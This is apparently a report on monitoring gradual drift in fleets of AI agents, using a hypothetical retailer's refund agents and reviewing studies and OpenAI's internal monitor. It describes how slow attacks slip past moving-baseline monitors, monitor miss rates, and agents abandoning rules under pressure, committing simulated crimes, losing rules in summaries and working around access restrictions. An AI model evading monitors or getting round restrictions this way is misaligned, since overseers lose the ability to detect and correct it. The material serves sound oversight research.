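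The researchers then made one agent start giving useless replies. When it changed over ten steps, the moving chart raised an alarm. When the same change took 800 steps, the baseline moved with it and the system mostly stayed within its limits, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. Helm and colleagues also prove that a slow enough attacker can always get past a moving baseline, up to a ceiling that depends on the system. For a larger set of 100 repeated simulations, they replaced the language model with a simpler program to save money.

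The same thing would happen at the retailer if the share of wrongly granted refunds rose by half a percentage point each month. The average of the past 30 days lags about 15 days behind, so the daily figure would stay only a quarter of a point above it. After a year, the share would be 6 points above a fixed baseline.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this choice between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow attacks. Their argument is convincing for monitors that compare a system with its past. It seems less convincing where an organisation has a written rule. The retailer, for example, can check refunds against the 30-day limit however much the agents have learned. But many agents do work for which nobody has written such a rule, and their monitors still face the choice.

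### False alarms across a fleet

A detector that works well on one agent can produce too many alarms on a fleet. On a chart with three-sigma limits, a normal process gives a false alarm at 0.27 per cent of checks, or about one in 370, as *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) explains. With one chart for each of N agents and one check a day, the expected number of false alarms is:

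$$0.0027 \times N$$

At this rate, the retailer's 400 agents would produce about one false alarm a day, which a member of staff can investigate. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, predicts that an average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The forecast is uncertain, but 150,000 agents would produce about 405 false alarms a day.

These figures assume that readings are normally distributed and independent, but real readings often depend on one another. During a winter sale, hundreds of refund agents may grant more requests than usual on the same day. An unannounced change to their shared model could have the same effect, so staff who see many alarms at once should look for a common cause before they examine agents one by one. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach* found a similar problem in a real factory, where ordinary control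 charts would have stopped the production line far more often than the existing rules did.

One remedy is to judge all the agents together. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) points to methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods convert each agent's reading into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. For a 10 per cent limit, the usual procedure would flag a single agent out of 400 only if its p-value were below 0.00025, about a tenth of the three-sigma level. On days when nothing has changed, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 10 per cent. However, a real change in a single agent would have to be larger or last longer to trigger an alarm.

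The problem is worse for monitors that judge every run. Suppose the retailer has corrected the date error and 1 run in 1,000 still deviates from the rule. A monitor flags 90 per cent of deviating runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. Of 20,000 daily runs, 20 deviate and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags about 200 of the 19,980 good runs. Only 18 of the 218 alerts, or 8 per cent, are real. This share is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of runs that deviate, TPR the share of those that the monitor flags, and FPR the share of good runs it flags wrongly, then:

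$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Precision depends heavily on how common deviations are, and this makes many published results hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios and no real agents. One language model wrote the scenarios, a second produced the governance logs and the first judged the results. They report that MI9 detected 99.81 per cent of violations, against 93.98 and 68.52 per cent for two combinations of existing tools. About 65 per cent of the scenarios contained an attack. Their "false positive rate", moreover, is the number of false alarms divided by all alarms, which is one minus precision and will look good whenever attacks are common. The same monitor at the retailer would give very different results on different mixtures of runs:

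| Share of runs that deviate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, as in the MI9 test | 11,700 | 70 | 99% |
| 2% | 360 | 196 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 200 | 8% |

The MI9 scenarios also provide little evidence about drift. Their categories include data poisoning, unauthorised access and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, but none covers gradual change.

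Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that this weakness is common. In 11 evaluations of detectors that read agents' logs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied the share. When the researchers assumed that attackers had hijacked 2 per cent of sessions, one detector's precision was 7.6 per cent, or 12 false alerts for every real one, even though it ranked a random hijacked session above a random good one 88 per cent of the time. If it flags 80 per cent of hijacked sessions, as its threshold was meant to ensure, its precision implies that it also flags about a fifth of the good ones, far more than the 1 per cent assumed for the retailer.

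Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors also depend on the conditions in which they were trained. When fewer than about half the tool calls in a test involved familiar tools, the detectors that had done better did worse than the others. No detector trained on one collection of logs did better than chance on a second, although one type was almost perfect when trained and tested within the second collection. A general-purpose language model that compared each action with the user's request did much better on the new logs, but only about 10 per cent of its alerts would be correct if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. The study covers attacks rather than drift, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Because unfamiliar tools affect detectors this much, the retailer would need to retest its detector whenever the agents get a new tool.

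A monitor with low precision can still be useful. If each check takes two minutes, one person could review the day's 218 alerts in about seven hours and find 18 of the 20 deviations. Checking every run would take 667 hours. The alerts should go to a person, because if each one automatically suspended an agent, false alerts alone would stop about 158 of the 400 agents at some point each day.

### From closer watching to retirement

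MI9 has four levels of response short of shutting an agent down. It treats drift alerts as risk factors rather than violations, and they usually lead first to closer monitoring or human review.

| Level | What MI9 does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Keeps the agent running with fuller logs and human checks on risky decisions | Staff confirm refunds above €100 |
| 2. Planning limits | Lets the agent finish its task but blocks new plans or goals until someone reviews it | The agent completes the refund it has begun |
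| 3. Tool restriction | Withdraws tools or makes them read-only | The agent can look up orders but cannot pay |
| 4. Isolation | Moves the agent to a test environment with simulated tools | The agent works on copies of requests and pays nobody |

Wang and colleagues argue that stopping an agent abruptly can itself do damage. A refund agent might record a refund as paid and stop before it sends the money. Isolation has a similar risk, because a simulated payment program reports success. If real customers could still reach the isolated agent, it would tell them their money was on its way, so the retailer has to send those customers to someone else first. Isolating 40 agents would leave 2,000 requests a day, or work for about eight people, so the number of available staff limits how many agents the retailer can isolate.

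In the synthetic tests, MI9 stopped about 58 per cent of attempted violations before they were complete, against 12 and 2 per cent for the two comparison systems. Its detection rate was 99.81 per cent, so many of the violations it detected would still have gone through. The retailer would therefore need a way to reverse wrong payments as well as spot them.

Demotion in the registry is a slower response. Under Kang and Wang's policy, a published agent that fails its tests becomes deprecated, then retires after a grace period, which is 30 days in their example. Other agents search the registry for help, so an agent that disappears from the results should gradually lose work. The paper is inconsistent about when an agent disappears. It defines deprecated agents as still appearing in the results with a warning, but describes them as excluded from the results in the trial. Neither version would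 stop the shoe agent, because customers reach it through the retailer's website, not the registry.

Retiring an agent should therefore include removing its access. Prakash and colleagues propose revoking its credentials automatically and keeping its decision logs. They also propose that managers track how many agents lack an active owner and how long it takes to revoke access after retirement.

Prakash and colleagues evaluated their design in 12,000 simulated runs of three imaginary hospital organisations that started with 4, 10 and 22 agents. The organisations had 56 to 63 per cent fewer incidents with the design than with no governance. However, the simulation contained no real agents, and this advantage follows largely from the researchers' assumptions. For example, they assumed a detection rate of 78 to 92 per cent for their own system and 25 to 50 per cent for a generic alternative.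 A more useful result is that the simulated organisations had 0.186 incidents per agent per month when adoption stalled partway, compared with 0.111 when it continued. The researchers also assumed, reasonably, that a registry alone would be good at detecting duplicate and ownerless agents but would detect almost no drift.

### Failures between agents and between organisations

The controls described so far can all work on the shoe agent and still miss a fault in how agents affect one another. In the loop between the refund agents and the agent that labels customers as trusted, each agent can stay close to its own baseline for a long time. To find the loop, the retailer has to measure something that both kinds of agent affect, such as the number of refunds per trusted customer. More generally, Helm and colleagues chart the behaviour of all the agents as one system. This can reveal an unusual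 change without anyone having to guess beforehand where it will appear, though someone still has to find the cause.

Other controls act on the interactions between agents. Prakash and colleagues put a layer between agents that determines which agent's decision prevails when they conflict. In their hospital example, while a clinical risk is unresolved, the agent that plans discharges cannot overrule the one that checks medication. The retailer could likewise rule that a fraud warning always blocks a refund. Such a rule settles open disagreements, but the refund and labelling agents never disagree, so it would not break their loop.

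MI9 tracks which agent gave work or permissions to which. If it withdraws the shoe agent's access to payments, it can also withdraw that access from any agents the shoe agent has started, so that the shoe agent can't hand the payment to one of them. MI9 can also respond when several agents together break a rule that none of them breaks alone. None of the attack categories in its tests was a coordination failure, so the results don't measure how well this works.

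How far such controls reach depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, distinguish three settings:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system.
- Federated governance: several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
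- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

The retailer has all three. Its engineers can change or stop the 250 agents they built. The 150 from the vendor look like part of the same fleet, but if the vendor controls their prompts and the choice of model, the retailer needs the vendor's cooperation to correct them. This is closer to federated governance, and the contract should settle who may suspend an agent and how fast the other side must respond. A courier company whose agents exchange delivery records with the retailer's is a clearer case of federated governance. Customers' own shopping agents belong to the open setting. They might try one excuse after another until a refund agent accepts a late return. The retailer can limit how many claims each customer makes, but it cannot inspect or stop those agents.

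Reid and colleagues argue that as agents move from the first setting to the third, the controls shift gradually from the deploying organisation to shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. Their framework draws on existing research and consultation with industry, so it shows who could act on a failure but doesn't measure how often failures occur. It also shows a limit of MI9, which assumes that the organisation can pause or contain the agents it monitors.

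Suppose the courier's agent starts putting the date a parcel left the warehouse in the field for the date the customer returned it. The retailer's agents then accept returns that are several days too late. They apply the rule correctly to the dates they receive, and the courier sees no complaints because its parcels still arrive. Neither company can find the fault by examining only its own agents. Someone has to compare the two sets of records, and the companies will do that routinely only if they have agreed to it beforehand.

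## Simulations and experiments that measure drift

The retailer must watch its 400 refund agents more closely if they are likely to drift quickly. Researchers have tried to measure how fast agents drift by simulating them and by giving real language models long tasks under controlled conditions. Their results conflict on whether drift speeds up, levels off or happens at all.

### The Agent Stability Index

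In *Agent Drift*, published in January 2026, the independent researcher Abhishek Rath distinguishes three types of drift. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the purpose of the task while still looking correct, such as when a financial agent that should report risks begins to emphasise opportunities. In coordination drift, agents work together less well, for example because the agent that assigns tasks keeps choosing the same few agents. In behavioural drift, an agent adopts a new way of working, such as storing interim results in its chat history instead of in the memory tool meant for them.

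Rath's Agent Stability Index (ASI) combines 12 measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability compared with the agent's first 20 interactions. If C, T, I and B are the averages of the three measures in each group, the index is:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

The retailer's refund agents might have these scores after a busy holiday season:

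| Group | Measures | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (C) | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; stability of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| Tool use (T) | Choice of tools; order of calls; settings | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Coordination (I) | Agreement between agents; messages per handover; adherence to roles | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
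| Behavioural boundaries (B) | Length of replies; new types of error; rate of human intervention | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Index | | | | 0.725 |

The method signals drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions, so it would flag these agents if they did not improve. If the window moves forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so they provide less confirmation than three non-overlapping windows would.

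A weighted average can also hide a serious failure. If the refund agents scored 0 on all three boundary measures and 1 on everything else, the index would be 0.80, so they could make new kinds of error and need constant correction by staff without setting off the alarm. The baseline is also short. An agent that decides 4 per cent of requests wrongly has a 44 per cent chance of making no mistakes in its first 20 decisions. Rath does not specify how to convert statistics with no upper limit to a 0-to-1 scale, so two organisations could calculate different values from the same logs.

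### Results from modelled agents

Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. A refund agent handling 50 requests a day would reach that point on its second day. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53 per cent of the financial workflows and 32 per cent of those in business automation, perhaps because financial analysis leaves more room for interpretation.

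Workflows with an index below 0.70 succeeded at 50.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for those above 0.85. The lower-scoring workflows needed human intervention 0.98 times per task, compared with 0.31 for the higher-scoring ones. The comparison of intervention rates is partly circular, because that rate is one of the 12 measures that determine which workflows count as drifting.

Rath also simulated three remedies, with 50 workflows for each and 50 for comparison:

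| Remedy | What it does | Reduction in the index's fall over 200 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory consolidation | Summarises the past 100 interactions every 50 turns and drops what seems irrelevant | 51.9% |
| Drift-aware routing | Gives work to the more stable agents and resets the others | 63.0% |
| Behavioural anchoring | Adds examples from the baseline period to the prompt, and more of them as drift grows | 70.4% |
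| All three | | 81.5% |

Using all three remedies together required 23 per cent more computing. The percentages given for the remedies measure how much of the index's fall each one prevented, although the paper's conclusion presents similar figures as reductions in errors. At the retailer, anchoring could do harm, because examples from the first days after launch would teach the agents the date error again.

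These results come from simulated agents. Rath gave the agents characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and generated the labels for right and wrong answers from the simulation's settings. How fast the agents drift therefore depends on rules that Rath chose and that the paper does not include. Some of its wording obscures this, such as the description of its data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services. A simulation can show only that an index follows the drift its designer put in, but Nannini and colleagues cite this index in their legal analysis as evidence that drift is measurable.

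The simulated index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath concludes that drift accelerates. Those two periods alone would lower the index by 0.54 points, but Rath also reports that its components lost only 45 or 46 per cent over 500 interactions. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it is doubtful that drift accelerated even in the simulation.

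### A trading fund with two goals

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment on real models, in which an agent managed investments for a fictional fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other text, gave it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received messages in favour of the other goal, such as emails from unhappy investors and news of successful competitors, but none told it directly to change its goal. If it began to buy the wrong stocks, it received news articles praising the fund's strategy.

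The researchers sorted the stocks into those that suited the agent's goal and those that suited the competing one. They also ran each agent without any pressure, as a baseline. The drift score is:

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into suitable stocks in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If an agent invests 80 per cent of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score isolates the effect of the pressure because it compares two runs, not an agent with its own past. However, it counts any negative difference as zero, so chance alone can raise the average. Two pairs of runs with differences of 0.1 and −0.1 would have an average score of 0.05, even though the pressure had no overall effect.

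The four models, all released in 2024, drifted heavily when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the agent that it had only one goal and should completely ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case and nearly eliminated it.

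Stronger instructions helped less when the agent had to change goals. In a second set of tests, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards, and they were worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and drifted only slightly, by failing to sell, even after a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments in which models process text).

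To find out why long phases caused drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the main cause. They then kept the original messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense sentences. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

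These scores are mainly of historical interest. Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare future models, because the best model they tested drifted too little to measure reliably.

### Newer models and inherited context

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, confirmed that newer models drift much less. They gave models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, the goal of making a profit in the same trading fund. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps of pressure. The older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

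GPT-4o mini then ran the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and each newer model took over for ten more. The newer model had the correct system prompt but also a record of everything its predecessor had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. When the inherited record also included a change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the goal and invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks their predecessor had bought.

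The researchers used a single record from GPT-4o mini for the takeover under pressure, so a different record might have affected the newer models more or less. The task also matters. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered after a takeover. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they did not test this.

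The retailer would create a similar situation if it replaced the model behind its refund agents but kept their notes and conversation histories. The new model could follow the 30-day rule in a release test with an empty memory, but grant late refunds when given the old notes. The retailer should therefore test the new model with a copy of the notes it will inherit, or start it with none.

Clearer instructions also helped in this experiment, but less consistently. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when the prompt explicitly stated that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held. Some apparent drift may therefore be a model's interpretation of an ambiguous rule, just as an agent might count from delivery when a refund rule omits the starting date.

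### When a rule conflicts with a model's training

Several of the same researchers found much stronger drift in programming agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in random order and one rule to follow throughout. The program code contained comments opposing the rule, in tones ranging from a colleague's tip to a regulator's warning. In one test, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments were in favour of checking again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke that rule.

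GPT-5 mini had shown almost no drift over 30 steps in the trading fund, so the number of steps does not predict how far a model will drift. Saebo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 gave up rules that conflicted with security or privacy much more readily than rules that protected either, probably because of their training. However, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up under pressure a rule that protected privacy.

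Because the tasks came in random order, harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise. But agents also saw more comments as they worked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of repeated persuasion. It also measures disobedience rather than harm. For example, an agent that refuses an instruction to write passwords into program code has deviated from intended behaviour, but many security specialists would prefer the refusal.

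The retailer's refund rule could also conflict with a model's training. Models learn to be helpful, and a customer who returns shoes on day 33 may explain that she was in hospital. If the agent keeps notes on such cases, it encounters the same kind of argument repeatedly. The retailer should therefore test more often the rules that require an agent to disappoint someone than the rules it would follow anyway.

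### Losing a rule in a single step

Drift can also be sudden. When an agent's history becomes too long, the software around it usually replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow rules that were in the replaced part. Seven models, most of them released in 2026, each received one of nine rules, did some harmless work and were then asked to do something the rule forbade. They never broke the rule with the full history in view, but broke it in 30 per cent of cases after one summary. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of cases.

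Several checks indicate that the loss of the rule caused this. In 81 cases reviewed by a panel of three language models, the agents broke 40 per cent of the rules that the summary left out and none of those it kept. Chen also edited the summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60 per cent of cases when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it.

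Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation. They rose by 43 percentage points for a $100 limit on purchases, which resembles the retailer's €200 limit. They did not rise for a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to refuse to disclose anyway. Violations also did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left intact, or when the software added the rule again after each summary. Adding the rule again prevented every violation in the main test and took about 47 tokens.

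Chen deliberately used short summaries, and longer ones preserved more rules. Even so, the experiment points to a risk in memory consolidation, which *Agent Drift* recommends as a remedy for drift. Summarising an agent's history can remove rules along with unneeded details. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls such losses "constraint drift", including when they occur as one agent delegates work to another, but it offers a framework rather than measurements.

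Sudden changes in single agents can look like gradual drift in a fleet. Suppose that each week, another 40 of the 400 refund agents summarise their histories for the first time, and each immediately starts to approve 30 per cent of claims above €200 without asking staff. The fleet's rate would rise by 3 percentage points a week and reach 30 per cent after ten weeks. Staff can recognise this pattern by arranging each agent's record by time since its first summary instead of by calendar date.

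### Groups of agents

The longest of these experiments on real models, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), placed ten agents in each of five identical simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could vote, trade and talk, and the rules forbade theft, violence and arson. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it.

| Model behind the agents | Crimes over 15 days | Agents alive at the end |
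|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rose at a nearly constant rate | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | Close to none | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rose rapidly until every agent had died, within four days | 0 |
| All four models | Rose rapidly, then levelled off | 3 |

The researchers counted crimes cumulatively, so the straight-line rise for the Gemini agents means that they broke the rules about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is steady deviation rather than growing drift. In the mixed town, crime may have levelled off partly because only three of the ten agents survived. The researchers suggest that the agents may also have restrained one another, but testing this would require a crime rate per living agent. The GPT-5 mini agents committed few crimes but also failed to organise or keep themselves alive, so a low crime count doesn't show that agents are working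 well. Refund agents that refused every request, for example, would never exceed a payment limit.

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which built the platform. They ran each town several times and report that the broad outcome stayed the same, but they show only one run of each. They also report that the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of itself. The retailer could see a similar effect when it connects its own agents to the vendor's.

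Interaction between agents also affects how much a sample of them can prove. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, started with eight identical copies of a model and gave them private briefs on how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds and others did not. Every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and afterwards. The answers of agents that had talked changed by about 0.18 points more on each of five traits than those of agents that had not.

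Conversation was not the only cause. Agents that wrote a similar amount alone showed about three-quarters of the extra change, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. A personality questionnaire also does not show whether agents do their work differently. But Zheng and colleagues are right to treat each group of interacting agents as one observation, because its members share a history. If N agents work in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group, a standard formula gives the number of independent agents that would provide as much information:

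$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 400 refund agents share notes in ten groups of 40. Even with a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 400 agents would provide only as much information as about 82 independent agents. An apparent change across the fleet would be less certain than if all 400 were independent.

### Does drift accelerate or settle?

The main evidence that drift levels off comes from *Drift No More?* by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025). They compared three smaller open models with GPT-4.1, their standard for good behaviour. At each turn of a conversation, they calculated how much a model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1. The difference fluctuated over eight to ten turns but did not keep growing.

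In one task, the models rewrote a passage under fixed constraints while users asked for increasingly conflicting changes. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence in the customer task by 6 to 12 per cent. The effect was less consistent in the rewriting task, where the estimated long-run level of divergence for the larger Llama model rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

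Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force pulls divergence back towards a stable level. To test this, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next, where D is the divergence at turn t:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

They interpret a negative slope b as the restoring force and estimate the stable level as −a/b. But random variation around a constant average m would also give a negative slope. If each turn is independent of the last, the expected next value is always m, so the expected change is m − D_t and the slope is −1. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for the larger Llama model, close to the −1 that noise alone would produce. With a slope below −2, the fitted line predicts ever wider swings, and the smaller Llama model had a slope of −2.44 with reminders.

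The absence of a clear rise contradicts the idea that every conversation steadily gets worse, but ten turns are too few to rule out a slow rise, and a stable divergence can still be large. Dongre and colleagues also derive a mathematical limit on drift, but they assume that each turn carries over less than all of the previous divergence. That assumption rules out unlimited growth from the start, just as the rules of Rath's simulation determine whether its agents' drift accelerates.

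Both patterns are possible, depending on how much of an earlier error carries over. Let d be the rise in the retailer's error rate since launch, s the new error that each month adds and λ (lambda) the share of the existing rise that persists or reproduces itself:

$$d_{t+1} = \lambda d_t + s$$

If s is half a percentage point a month, the rise develops as follows:

| Carry-over (λ) | After 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Pattern |
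|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 2.3 points | Settles at 2.5 points |
| 1.0 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | Rises steadily |
| 1.1 | 1.1 points | 3.9 points | 10.7 points | Accelerates |

These cases differ enormously after a year, but a sample of 500 decisions could not distinguish them after two months, and neither could an experiment that covers only the beginning. The retailer can learn more by asking what determines λ. Regularly deleting old notes or correcting them to match the rule would lower it. The loop between the refund agents and the agent that labels customers could raise it above 1, because each wrong refund makes another more likely. The acceleration would eventually stop because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, but by then the retailer would have lost a great deal of money.

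### From short experiments to months of work

The studies differ greatly in how long they followed agents and in what the retailer could learn from them:

| Study | Longest run | Models | What it can show about a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Drift* | 1,847 interactions | Simulated | Which measures to consider, but not how fast agents drift |
| Arike and colleagues | 74 steps | Real | How to measure the effect of pressure on a goal |
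| Menon and colleagues | About 50 steps | Real | Whether a new model continues an old one's faults |
| Saebo and colleagues | 12 tasks | Real | Which rules agents are most likely to abandon |
| Chen | One session | Real | Whether a rule survives a summary |
| Akkil and colleagues | 15 days | Real | How agents in a group affect one another |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 rounds | Real | Why interacting agents are not independent samples |
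| Dongre and colleagues | About 10 turns | Real | Whether divergence grows within a conversation |

None of the experiments followed real agents doing ordinary company work for months. They also aimed to keep each agent's model fixed, except when testing a takeover. A fixed model makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes unannounced changes by a provider, which are the best-documented source of drift. Most experiments also applied, within a few dozen steps, pressure that a refund agent might meet only occasionally.

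Most of these results apply only to agents that carry information over from one request to the next. If a refund agent starts each request with an empty context and keeps no notes, earlier requests can't affect how it handles later ones. If its error rate rises, staff should look for a change in the model, prompt, tools or requests.

The retailer could run the missing experiment itself on agents that do keep notes. If its agents shared notes in 40 groups of ten, it could clear the notes of 20 randomly chosen groups every week and let the other 20 keep theirs. All the agents would use the same model and prompt. Checking 25 decisions from each group against the refund rule would take about 33 hours a month. If errors rose equally in both halves, the notes would probably not be the cause. If errors rose only among agents that kept their notes, the retailer could track the gap between the halves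 over the following months to see whether the drift was settling or accelerating.

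## Monitoring records and surveys from companies that run agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have monitored real agents at work for longer than any of those experiments lasted. Both companies use large numbers of agents for their own programming and research, and both published figures from their monitoring in 2026. Evidence about other companies comes mostly from surveys, and some of the survey publishers sell software for managing agents.

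### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's staff use agents that write and run software inside the company. The agents can reach some internal systems, read the code of the safeguards that restrict them and, in some cases, try to change it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor, built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that reviews runs within 30 minutes after they end. The monitor reads the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. It gives each run a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

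By March 2026 the monitor had read tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan. The deviations were mainly agents working around restrictions to finish a user's task.

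The monitor compares a run with what the user wanted and with OpenAI's security and compliance rules, so it does not need a baseline. At the hypothetical retailer, such a monitor could catch the refund agents' date error on the first day, as long as the written rule specified that the 30 days run from purchase.

The alerts also led OpenAI to correct its own instructions, which it found had encouraged one agent to keep trying to get round a message that denied it access. After staff changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 would require an organisation to review whether such a partial fix was enough.

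If the monitor read 30 million runs, 1,000 alerts would be one in 30,000 runs, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good runs, as in the earlier retailer calculation, would have produced about 2,000 false alerts a day, so OpenAI's monitor must have a far lower false alarm rate at the moderate level.

### What the alert count leaves out

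A low alert count can mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. If A is the number of real deviations the monitor finds and m is its miss rate, the share it fails to find, then the true number of deviations N is:

$$N = \frac{A}{1-m}$$

Suppose half of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from tests and the other 500 were all real deviations. The true number then depends almost entirely on the miss rate:

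| Miss rate | Real deviations | Share of 30 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 556 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 99% | 50,000 | 1 in 600 |

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure what share of deviations its monitoring misses in open-ended real work. Its record therefore gives a rough minimum for the number of deviations, but no maximum.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret. If 20 runs had involved serious scheming and the monitor had a 90 per cent chance of missing each one, it would have had a 12 per cent chance of missing all 20 (0.9²⁰). That chance would be higher if the cases were similar, because the monitor would tend to miss them for the same reason.

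OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence that its miss rate is not very high. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor caught them all, its miss rate for such cases would very probably be below 14 per cent, but with only three reports it could be as high as 63 per cent. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which should be easier for a monitor to detect.

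Planted faults provide a better test because staff know how many there are. OpenAI ran a test in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to a program, and the company's latest monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI cautions that this test is easier for the monitor than monitoring real work in several ways.

The retailer could test its own monitor in the same way. Suppose the monitor flags 18 of each day's 20 wrong refund decisions and misses two. Staff checking unflagged decisions at random would have to read about 9,900 of them, which would take 330 hours, to find a single miss. If they instead planted 100 wrong decisions and the monitor caught 90, they would know within an hour or two that it misses about 10 per cent of errors of that kind, give or take 6 percentage points. They should plant different kinds of error, including ones that the monitor's designers did not have in mind.

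OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly in bespoke or local set-ups. Out of 30 million runs, that would be fewer than 30,000. At one alert per 30,000 runs, the company would expect to have missed at most one alert. But a developer who builds an unusual set-up may also have removed other safeguards, so these runs could be riskier than average.

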